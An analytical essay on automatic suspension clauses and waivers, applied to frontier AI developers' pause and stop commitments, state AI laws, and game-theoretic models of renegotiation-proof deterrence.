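# Automatic suspension clauses in AI access and safety commitments, and what waivers do to them

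## What an automatic suspension clause is and how it can be set aside

An automatic suspension clause is a term in a contract, law, treaty or company policy that stops a permission or activity when a named breach or event occurs, without anyone having to make a new decision. Such clauses are common outside technology. For example, a country that falls two years behind on its United Nations dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, and a bank's duty to keep lending can end as soon as a borrower becomes insolvent. In artificial intelligence (AI), these clauses can govern a customer's access to a model, a buyer's supply of chips, or a developer's own training runs.

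Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a key part of these frameworks "if-then commitments", which tie a specific response to a capability threshold (a level of ability fixed in advance). For instance, if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the developer adds security measures and deployment controls. A commitment works as a suspension clause when the promised response is a halt.

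Most such clauses can be set aside by waiving the suspension, extending a permission past its end date, reading the trigger narrowly or rewriting the rule. Whether a clause keeps any force despite these options depends a good deal on how its parts work together.

### The parts of a clause

The clause below is invented, and a real one would be longer. In it, a developer supplies a frontier model to a company (the Customer), and an outside firm (the Auditor) checks how the company uses it.

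> 1. The Customer shall let only vetted staff use the Model.
> 2. If the Auditor finds that anyone else has used the Model, the Customer's access is suspended from that hour.
> 3. Access resumes when the Auditor confirms that the Customer has closed the gap.
> 4. Paragraph 2 does not apply while the Customer needs the Model to respond to a public emergency.
> 5. The Developer may waive a suspension in writing for up to 30 days, and may renew the waiver.
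> 6. The Developer may change the definition of "vetted staff" on 30 days' notice.

Paragraph 1 sets out the duty. The trigger, in paragraph 2, is use of the Model by somebody outside the vetted staff. The Auditor's finding is the determination, which needs a separate name because the outsider may have been using the Model for months before the Auditor looks. The suspension follows. Closing the gap is the cure, and the return of access under paragraph 3 is the restoration. Paragraphs 4 to 6 contain the exits.

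Real contracts have a similar structure. The World Bank's *Condições Gerais BIRD 2018* (2018), the general conditions for its loans, list thirteen kinds of event that allow the Bank to stop a borrower from drawing money, from missed payments to fraud. One of them is a suspension under another agreement with the Bank. The borrower cannot draw again until the event has ceased, unless the Bank allows it sooner. So a borrower can regain access to the loan by fixing the breach or by persuading the Bank to overlook it. A sample loan clause in Law Insider's *Suspension of Commitments* also allows for both, restoring the suspended part of the loan if the default is "waived, cured or removed" in time. The fact that lending has resumed therefore doesn't show whether the breach was fixed or waived.

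### "Is suspended" and "may suspend"

Replace "access is suspended" in paragraph 2 with "the Developer may suspend access", and a Developer who does nothing leaves the Customer connected. Under the original wording, a Developer who does nothing after the Auditor's finding leaves the Customer cut off. The difference lies in the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything. With an automatic clause, whoever wants the activity to continue has to act, and usually has to put a name to the decision. With a discretionary clause that burden falls on whoever wants it to stop. (A snapback, such as the one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, applies the automatic default to restrictions that have already been lifted: they return unless somebody decides to keep them off.)

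The UN rule is automatic in form. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter (*Chapter IV*), a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions "shall have no vote". Much of the rest of the law makes suspension a choice. The Vienna Convention on treaties, as reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, only "entitles" a state to invoke the other side's material breach as a ground for suspending a treaty. If the treaty has many parties, all the parties other than the one in breach can suspend it by unanimous agreement. The World Bank likewise "may, by notice" suspend.

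Ordinary contracts for access to AI models can also make suspension discretionary. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking its usage rules, among other grounds. Anthropic therefore decides both whether the customer has broken the rules and how to respond. It commits to making reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

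A single contract can contain both automatic and optional clauses. In a sample loan agreement on Law Insider's *Event of Suspension* page, most defaults make the whole debt payable at once (known as acceleration) "at Lender's option", but acceleration is "automatic and not optional" if the borrower becomes insolvent. In the United States, automatic acceleration lets a lender claim the full amount from a guarantor when the borrower enters bankruptcy, while acceleration elsewhere is discretionary, according to Clifford Chance's *Insolvency and automatic acceleration in US Chapter 11* (2025). This suggests that drafters choose automatic wording where waiting for a decision would put the lender at a specific disadvantage.

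A suspension clause can also be only partly automatic. Under Article 19, a UN member too far in arrears "shall have no vote", but somebody has to add up the arrears. In an early dispute over the article, opponents of its use argued that the Assembly would first have to approve the suspension by a two-thirds vote, and that unpaid assessments for two peacekeeping forces did not count as arrears. The article's wording alone did not settle either point.

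### Five ways around the clause

Suppose that on 1 March an unvetted visiting contractor uses the Model at the Customer's office. Paragraph 2 should then suspend the Customer's access, but there are five ways in which the suspension might not take effect or might not last long.

The Developer can waive the suspension. For example, the Auditor reports the contractor on 3 March, access stops, and on 4 March the Developer writes that the Customer may carry on for 30 days. The Developer may have decent reasons for doing this. Morgan Lewis' *Suspension Rights in SaaS Agreements* (2021), a law firm's note on software contracts, warns that even a brief suspension of a critical service can be disastrous for a business, and advises customers to strike out the supplier's right to suspend altogether in such cases. The customers a cut-off would hurt most therefore have the most reason to resist it, and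 are probably the hardest to cut off.

A written waiver leaves a record, but a supplier with a discretionary right to suspend can let a breach pass without creating one. Under Anthropic's terms, failing to use a right, or delaying its use, does not waive it. The supplier can therefore still suspend, though the customer may now expect it to let the next breach pass too.

The clause can also be avoided if nobody makes the determination. The Auditor might lack the staff to look, or might decide that a contractor who sat beside an employee did not "use" the Model. Paragraph 2 depends on a finding, so without one the Customer stays connected whatever happened on 1 March. Construction contracts offer a partial answer. Fenwick Elliott's *Suspension and Termination* explains that under the widely used FIDIC forms, a contractor may suspend work if the engineer fails to certify payment. The invented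 clause could similarly make access lapse on the first of each month unless the Auditor has certified that only vetted staff used the Model. A missing report would then trigger suspension instead of preventing it, but the Auditor could still certify too readily.

The Developer can also change the rule before anyone breaks it. If the Customer mentions in January that contractors are coming, the Developer can give notice under paragraph 6 and redefine "vetted staff" to include them. There is then no breach by 1 March, so no waiver is needed. Anthropic has a similar power to update its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

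Developers revise their own safety frameworks often enough for this route to matter, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped an earlier promise to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at the point where AI would substantially accelerate research from 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x". The later version kept the phrase about substantial acceleration but dropped the number, which makes it much easier to dispute whether the threshold has been reached. The 75% covers commitments of every kind, from testing methods to governance, so it cannot be read as a rate for stop clauses.

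The fourth route is an escape clause, which requires no change to the rule. If the contractor was helping a hospital recover from a cyberattack, for example, paragraph 4 would apply. No one would need to waive the suspension, because the parties agreed in advance that it would not cover this case. But paragraph 4 has a weakness. It doesn't say who decides whether there was an emergency, so the Customer will decide first.

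Article 19 is better designed on this point because it specifies both the condition for a waiver and who can grant it. The General Assembly may let a member in arrears keep voting if it accepts that circumstances outside the member's control caused the missed payments. This condition appears to have helped somewhat to separate members that couldn't pay from those that could. Africanews' *Libya denied the right to vote at the United Nations* (2016) reported that the Assembly had exempted five poor and conflict-torn countries, while Libya, apparently thought able to pay, lost its vote and needed to pay at least 1.4 million dollars.

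The last route is to renew a waiver repeatedly. The waiver of 4 March runs out on 3 April, and the Developer extends it for another 30 days, then again. One waiver and eleven renewals keep the Customer connected for 360 days, though each decision covers only 30. The UN's exemptions expire too. In 1996 the UN General Assembly let Liberia and Rwanda vote through its next session and made any extension subject to review by its Committee on Contributions. Later exemptions were still often repeated. According to the United Nations, delegates unanimously backed exempting four of the five countries exempted in early 2016 for another session later that year. *UNGA allows 3 states in serious arrears to vote* (The Weekend Leader, 2021) reported that in October 2021 the Assembly again exempted three of those four: the Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, and Somalia. These are poor countries, and the conditions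 beyond their control may well have persisted. Repeated renewals can come from honest review or from habit, and the dates alone don't show which.

### Who holds the waiver

Only the lender can forgive a borrower's missed payment, because the right being given up is the lender's. It can refuse, or ask for a fee or tighter terms in return. A developer that promises to stop training at some threshold, but keeps the power to waive that promise, is like a borrower that can forgive its own missed payments.

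Philosophers have debated a similar arrangement, the duty owed to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* illustrates the problem with a five-dollar debt. If you owe a friend five dollars, you have to pay unless the friend lets you off. If you owe yourself five dollars, you can let yourself off whenever you like, so it is hard to see what the debt amounts to. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in *Part II* of *Leviathan* that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." In 1959 Marcus Singer argued that there are no duties to oneself, because a duty to someone gives that person a right, whoever has a right can give it up and release the other party, and nobody can release himself from an obligation. Baehni (2023) describes the underlying intuition that we think of duties as binding because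 the power to release us lies with another individual.

There are three main replies, each with a rough parallel in developers' promises. Singer accepts his own conclusion and treats a "promise to oneself" as an expression of resolve. On that view, a pause commitment that the developer can waive tells others what the developer currently intends but does not constrain it. Others, mostly followers of Kant, hold that duties to oneself exist but that nobody can waive them. The closest an institution can get to this is to give the waiver power to an outsider instead of the developer. Muñoz argues in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that self-release is possible and coherent, so the existence of that power does not show that the duty was empty.

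The analogy is imperfect because a published policy has an audience. Employees, customers and regulators who relied on the policy can penalize a developer for breaking it, even if none of them could have released the developer from it. This is probably the best argument that a promise the developer can waive by itself has some force. But they first have to notice the change. Zhu found that, in the eight revisions for which a developer had published some account of its changes, a reader of that account could not identify 64% of the material changes. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). The overall figure drops to 30% if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure. Language models did the second coding, and there was no human coder independent of the author. Even at the lower figure, outsiders could not punish many of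 the changes without comparing the two texts line by line. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that developers revise these commitments unilaterally and that no external mechanism takes over if a company's internal governance fails.

In the invented clause, the Developer can waive the Customer's duty, much as a lender can waive a borrower's. But a bank that forgives a loan bears most of the loss itself, whereas if an unvetted user does something terrible with the Model, much of the harm falls on people who never signed the contract. The Developer also collects the Customer's fees, so it would weigh a waiver differently from a third party with no stake in them.

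### Deterring breaches and stopping the activity

A suspension clause can deter breaches and can stop the activity after one, but evidence that it does one is weak evidence that it does the other. It deters when the Customer vets its contractors because it fears losing access. It stops the activity when the Customer actually loses access to the Model on 3 March and doesn't regain it until it has fixed the problem.

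Suppose 100 customers sign the invented clause. Without it, 20 of them would have let outsiders in. With it, five do, and the Developer waives four of the five suspensions. Someone who studied only the breaches would conclude that the clause fails four times in five, although it prevented 15 of 20 breaches. The remaining breaches are also an unusual sample, because some customers expected a waiver and others could not avoid breaking the rule, and waivers are most likely in both cases. It could equally happen that all 20 customers let outsiders in despite the clause and the Developer suspended every one, in which case the clause would have stopped the activity each time but deterred nobody.

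A clause that has never triggered a suspension is even harder to interpret, because different histories leave the same record of zero suspensions. The clause may have deterred every customer from letting outsiders in, or no customer may have wanted to. The Auditor may never have checked, or the Developer may have kept redefining "vetted staff" a month before each problem arose.

Sometimes there is evidence that a suspension clause changed a member's behaviour even though it was not triggered. While the United States was withholding UN dues to protest the slow pace of reform, it historically paid just enough at the end of each year to keep its vote. The size and timing of those payments are good evidence that Article 19 of the UN Charter influenced what it paid. But the clause demanded little, because a member that stays just short of two years' arrears keeps its vote and still owes most of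 the money.

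## What AI safety commitments now say about stopping

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise has no exception for a company whose competitors do not stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so what it has promised depends mostly on its own safety framework.

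Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The terms below for Google DeepMind come from the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework.

Two other documents involve governments. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length.

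| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Who can waive or amend | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company cannot keep risk below its own threshold | The company | Development and deployment | The company sets and revises its thresholds | How it implements the commitments, minus sensitive details |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and deployment, for as long as needed | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports every 3–6 months; each new version by its effective date |
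| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Release at High; further development at Critical | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Test findings; any reduction made because of a competitor |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability level without adequate mitigations | Google's internal governance bodies | Release; possibly development | Google | It aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
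| EU Code, safety chapter | Risk that is unacceptable under the developer's criteria | The developer, under European Commission supervision | Development, sale and use | The developer can revise its criteria but cannot waive the AI Act | Summaries where needed; the full framework goes to the EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | None | No one | Nothing | No procedure; the accord is voluntary | No publication duty in its four layers of controls |

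### What would trigger a halt

Of the three developers, OpenAI has the plainest stop rule. Its framework sets two levels for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. The wording is mandatory, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and writes the standard that would end the halt.

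The rewrite may change this rule. OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates from 2023. A developer that revises a threshold just as its models reach it has an obvious chance to weaken it, although OpenAI also said it was applying tougher safeguards than before.

OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.) If OpenAI made this a binding rule, a missing document would stop the run, just as a missing certificate from the Auditor would cut off the Customer in the earlier invented clause. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured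 argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

Anthropic's trigger is much narrower. Its duty to delay applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

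In July, Anthropic revised the second test to settle how it applies when AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress this year, but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the test is not met because overall progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define. The reasoning is defensible, but it means that AI could take over a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering any duty to delay.

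Google DeepMind has a stricter rule for releasing a model than for training it. If a model approaches a critical capability level and the available mitigations look insufficient, the company may put development on hold, but it is not required to. Before release, one of Google's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate. If no one decides, the model therefore cannot be released, but training can continue.

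Under the EU Code, a developer that has signed the safety chapter may proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce the risks first and, where necessary, keep the model off the market or recall it. The weak point is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its own model meets them.

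The White House accord has no stop rule. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company monitors its models, assigns an internal team to check the controls, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and reports the results to an independent board committee. The team and the committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the company could keep training while it fixes them. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, so they could add a stop rule later.

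### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

All three developers tie some of their safeguards to what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had announced the change, but would find it harder to compare the two developers' safeguards because developers keep many security details private.

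Google DeepMind keeps more discretion. It presents some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The passage sets no test for deciding that others have fallen short, and no minimum for DeepMind's own safeguards.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection and delay until it does.

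Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to develop highly capable models. If both competitors have contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good. If one of them has not, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. A developer would probably feel most pressure to cut corners in this second case, when a close competitor is careless.

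The first promise can also lapse without a waiver. Anthropic must delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a competitor catches up three months into a delay, the duty ends even if Anthropic has not contained the risk. If the invented clause worked this way, the Customer would regain access once another company also started letting in unvetted staff.

Anthropic defends this approach as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that an unconditional pause could make the world less safe. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

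Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, largely accept this argument but think that dropping the unilateral pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic's earlier policy also had an escape clause tied to competitors, but it started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors did not keep up. The current policy starts with weaker safeguards and requires stronger ones only if competitors do more or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

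The value of one developer stopping alone depends largely on how competitors and governments would react. If they ignored the pause, the developer would give up its position for little benefit. But Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly show that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could push others to act. They think that publishing a report that the risk was unacceptably high, while defending deployment, would not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

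Another argument, which Anthropic used for its February rewrite, is that a strict pause rule makes the determination less honest. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a developer to stop, the developer has a reason not to declare it. Anthropic had faced this problem two weeks earlier, when it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a research-automation threshold in the old policy (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This gave the company a lot of room to reach the less burdensome conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

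Softening the consequence reduces this incentive, but the same people still make the determination. The incentive would return if Anthropic were clearly ahead, because a finding that its model was highly capable could then require a delay.

### Who can set the rule aside

Anthropic's policy has no separate waiver procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The same person can therefore help decide whether a model has triggered a delay, interpret the rule that requires the delay, and propose a different rule.

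The policy requires both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

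This requirement is the closest the policy comes to giving an outsider a say over a waiver. But it applies only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, and a company can usually describe its reasons in more than one way.

Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. They must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so their criticism could arrive after the decision. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

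The chief executive and the officer must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. Even so, Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July, and three of them defined or redefined the research-automation threshold. It discloses these changes well by the standards that Zhu found across the industry. It keeps a public changelog and promises to publish each version by the day it takes effect, so readers can at least find out that the trigger has changed.

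Anthropic has put many of its more ambitious safety plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public targets, "not hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can compare the results with the original targets. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards by 1 January 2027. The company reported finishing on 6 October and removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October.

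More rules may follow, as Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out further voluntary steps that he hopes "to formalize over time" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses newly trained AI to research future models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Until Anthropic writes such steps into its policy, it can presumably drop them without asking the board to approve an amendment.

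These texts show which decisions a developer has kept for itself, but they are a poor guide to how it will behave. The same November essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic presented the pause as voluntary, and its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Conversely, a developer with a mandatory stop rule can keep going by never finding that the trigger has occurred.

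### What California and New York add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy a model.

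SB 53 does not require the framework to include a stop rule. A developer could describe a process in which executives weigh the risks and decide whether to stop, and comply by following it. If the developer promised a halt, it would have to keep that promise for as long as the promise remained in the framework.

The developer can change the framework without anyone's permission, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

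New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law on the central points. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and must publish any material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. The maximum penalty is one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could not have rewritten that stop rule themselves, but the amendments removed it.

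Under both laws, it can also be unclear which document a developer has to follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better known, but the company says it handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model is in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the compliance framework doesn't repeat that promise, Anthropic could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53.

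The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework whatever Anthropic calls it, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if Anthropic falsely told the public it was following the policy. A court might accept either side's reading, so the legal force of Anthropic's best-known commitments is uncertain.

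### The cost of breaking a rule and of changing it

Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 has promised in its framework not to release a model that can help with biological weapons until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. On 1 March the developer finds that a new model has this ability. The laboratory needs six more weeks, but the developer wants to release the model on 2 March.

If the developer releases the model without changing its framework, it breaks its own rule and could face a penalty. But it could instead change the framework on 1 March to accept an internal test, run that test overnight, and release the model on 2 March. It would then have until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification. The release itself would probably comply, though the Attorney General might call it misleading to leave the old framework on the developer's website in the meantime.

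SB 53 therefore penalizes a developer for quietly waiving a rule, but requires little more than an explanation when the developer rewrites it. The explanation still has some value, because a justification written to excuse one urgent release may look bad. But the public may learn of the change only after the release. Anthropic has promised to publish changes by the date they take effect, which would give slightly more warning than SB 53 requires.

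An escape clause makes compliance even easier. If OpenAI's framework under SB 53 included the terms that let it respond to a less careful competitor, OpenAI could use them properly and still comply. Vague wording also helps, since Google DeepMind could hardly break a rule under which its response "may" include a hold. A duty to follow published promises therefore gives developers a reason to promise less or to use vaguer wording.

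The penalties are also small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above California's 500-million-dollar cutoff. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's market value had settled at around 1.3 trillion dollars after its November stock market debut, and one million dollars is less than a millionth of that. Several violations would cost more, but a fine of this size is unlikely to persuade a developer to accept a delay that would cost it tens of millions of dollars. A lawsuit that exposed internal messages about the decision might worry the developer more.

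Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the White House accord is public, the Federal Trade Commission could use federal consumer protection law to punish companies that break their promises under it. That seems plausible for a company that promised to use an independent auditor and never hired one. It would not help the commission enforce a halt, because the accord contains no promise to halt. The same argument might apply to a company's own framework, but it would be hard to prove that the company broke a promise to use its "best judgment."

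The EU can impose much larger penalties. A developer that breaks the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that rewrites its own framework must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, and must send the revised framework to the AI Office within five business days. If the Commission disagrees that the risks are under control, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. But the Commission has to decide to act, and until it does, a model that the developer has judged acceptable stays on the market.

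## When a threat that can be waived still deters: theory and laboratory tests

Under the invented clause, a suspension means that the Customer loses the Model and the Developer loses the Customer's fees. By the time the Auditor reports the visiting contractor, a suspension can't undo the breach, so both companies may be better off if the Developer waives the suspension. The Customer can work this out in advance, and if it is confident of a waiver, the threat gives it little reason to vet anyone.

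Economists have studied this problem mostly in other settings, such as price-fixing, bank loans and exchange rates. Their models suggest that a threat can still deter after many waivers, depending on who gains from enforcing it, who loses from a waiver and whether anyone will admit that a breach has occurred.

### When both sides would rather forget the breach

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, analysed a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or "fink". Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both fink. If only one finks, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. The players could try to sustain cooperation by threatening that both will fink forever after a single betrayal. Under standard theory, this threat is credible because neither player would gain by backing out alone. But if the players can talk, one can propose going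 back to 2 points each, and both gain by agreeing. A player who expects to renegotiate in this way has little to fear from the threat.

Farrell and Maskin call a plan "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never puts the players in a position that both like less than another position the same plan could produce. A plan that threatens endless mutual defection but also allows for mutual cooperation fails this test, because both players prefer cooperation.

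A different punishment can deter cheating and gives the injured player no reason to waive it. After a betrayal, the offender must cooperate for one round while the injured player defects, and then both cooperate again. The offender gains 1 point by cheating (3 instead of 2) but loses 3 in the punishment round (−1 instead of 2), so cheating leaves the offender worse off if the next round matters to them more than a third as much as the current one. The injured player gets 3 points in the punishment round, compared with 2 for forgiving the offender.

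More generally, the punishment must leave the offender worse off than usual, even if the offender responds as well as possible, and must leave the punisher at least as well off as usual. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the proof that these conditions are enough, and fixed the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

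An ordinary suspension is more like mutual finking, because the Developer loses fees while the Customer loses access. If the Customer had to keep paying while suspended, the suspension would be closer to a penance, and the Developer would lose little by enforcing the clause. It would then be important for the Auditor to keep deciding whether a breach occurred, because a Developer that profits from suspensions has a reason to claim breaches that never happened.

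Some situations offer no such punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-scissors-paper, both players get nothing if they make the same choice. A player under punishment can always do at least as well as the punisher, so no punishment survives renegotiation. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that such games are exceptional and that, if two players are patient enough, there is generally an efficient arrangement that passes the weak test.

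A developer's promise to halt its own training may be one of the harder cases, because nobody inside the company clearly gains from enforcing the halt. Its competitors might gain, but they have no say over the waiver.

How people treat a request for leniency also matters. A contract could add ten days to a suspension whenever the Customer asks for a waiver, which would make asking risky. If the Developer also benefited from refusing such requests, even a suspension that hurts both companies might last. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, which models renegotiation more directly, finds that a renegotiation-proof outcome always exists.

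### Money already spent

The economist János Kornai noticed that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a bank interested only in profit can have the same problem.

Suppose a poor project costs 1 million dollars in each of two years and returns 1.5 million at the end. No bank would knowingly fund it, but in their model the bank cannot tell a poor project from a good one until it has spent the first million. At that point, spending another million returns 1.5 million, so the bank does better by continuing. The entrepreneur benefits personally if the project is finished and loses out if it is stopped, so he applies for the loan because he expects the bank to continue.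 If the bank could commit to stopping, he would not apply.

Dewatripont and Maskin propose dividing the lending. If the first bank has only 1 million to lend, the second million must come from another bank, which will want a share of the return. The first bank then has less reason to supervise the project well. If poorer supervision cuts the expected return to 0.9 million, refinancing would lose money, so the threat to stop becomes credible. But the same arrangement can also deny funding to good projects that take a long time to pay off.

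An AI developer that has just spent a billion dollars on training faces a similar choice. If it then finds that the model's safeguards are inadequate, it cannot recover the money, so release may look worthwhile even if the developer would never have started training had it known. A commitment to check the safeguards before training is therefore probably easier to keep. Requiring the developer to buy outside insurance for any release under a waiver could also help, because paying for it would reduce the developer's gain from the release.

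Dewatripont and Maskin add in a footnote that the threat of jail may not be very credible when the bank needs the entrepreneur to finish the project. A government's threat to cut off its only supplier of a critical AI system could lack credibility for the same reason.

### How many waivers a threat can survive

Suppose the Customer would gain 30 (in thousands of dollars, say) by letting unvetted staff use the Model, and a suspension would cost it 100. The Auditor detects 80% of breaches, and the Developer waives a fraction *w* of the resulting suspensions. If the Customer cares only about its average gain or loss, the clause deters it as long as

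0.8 × (1 − *w*) × 100 > 30.

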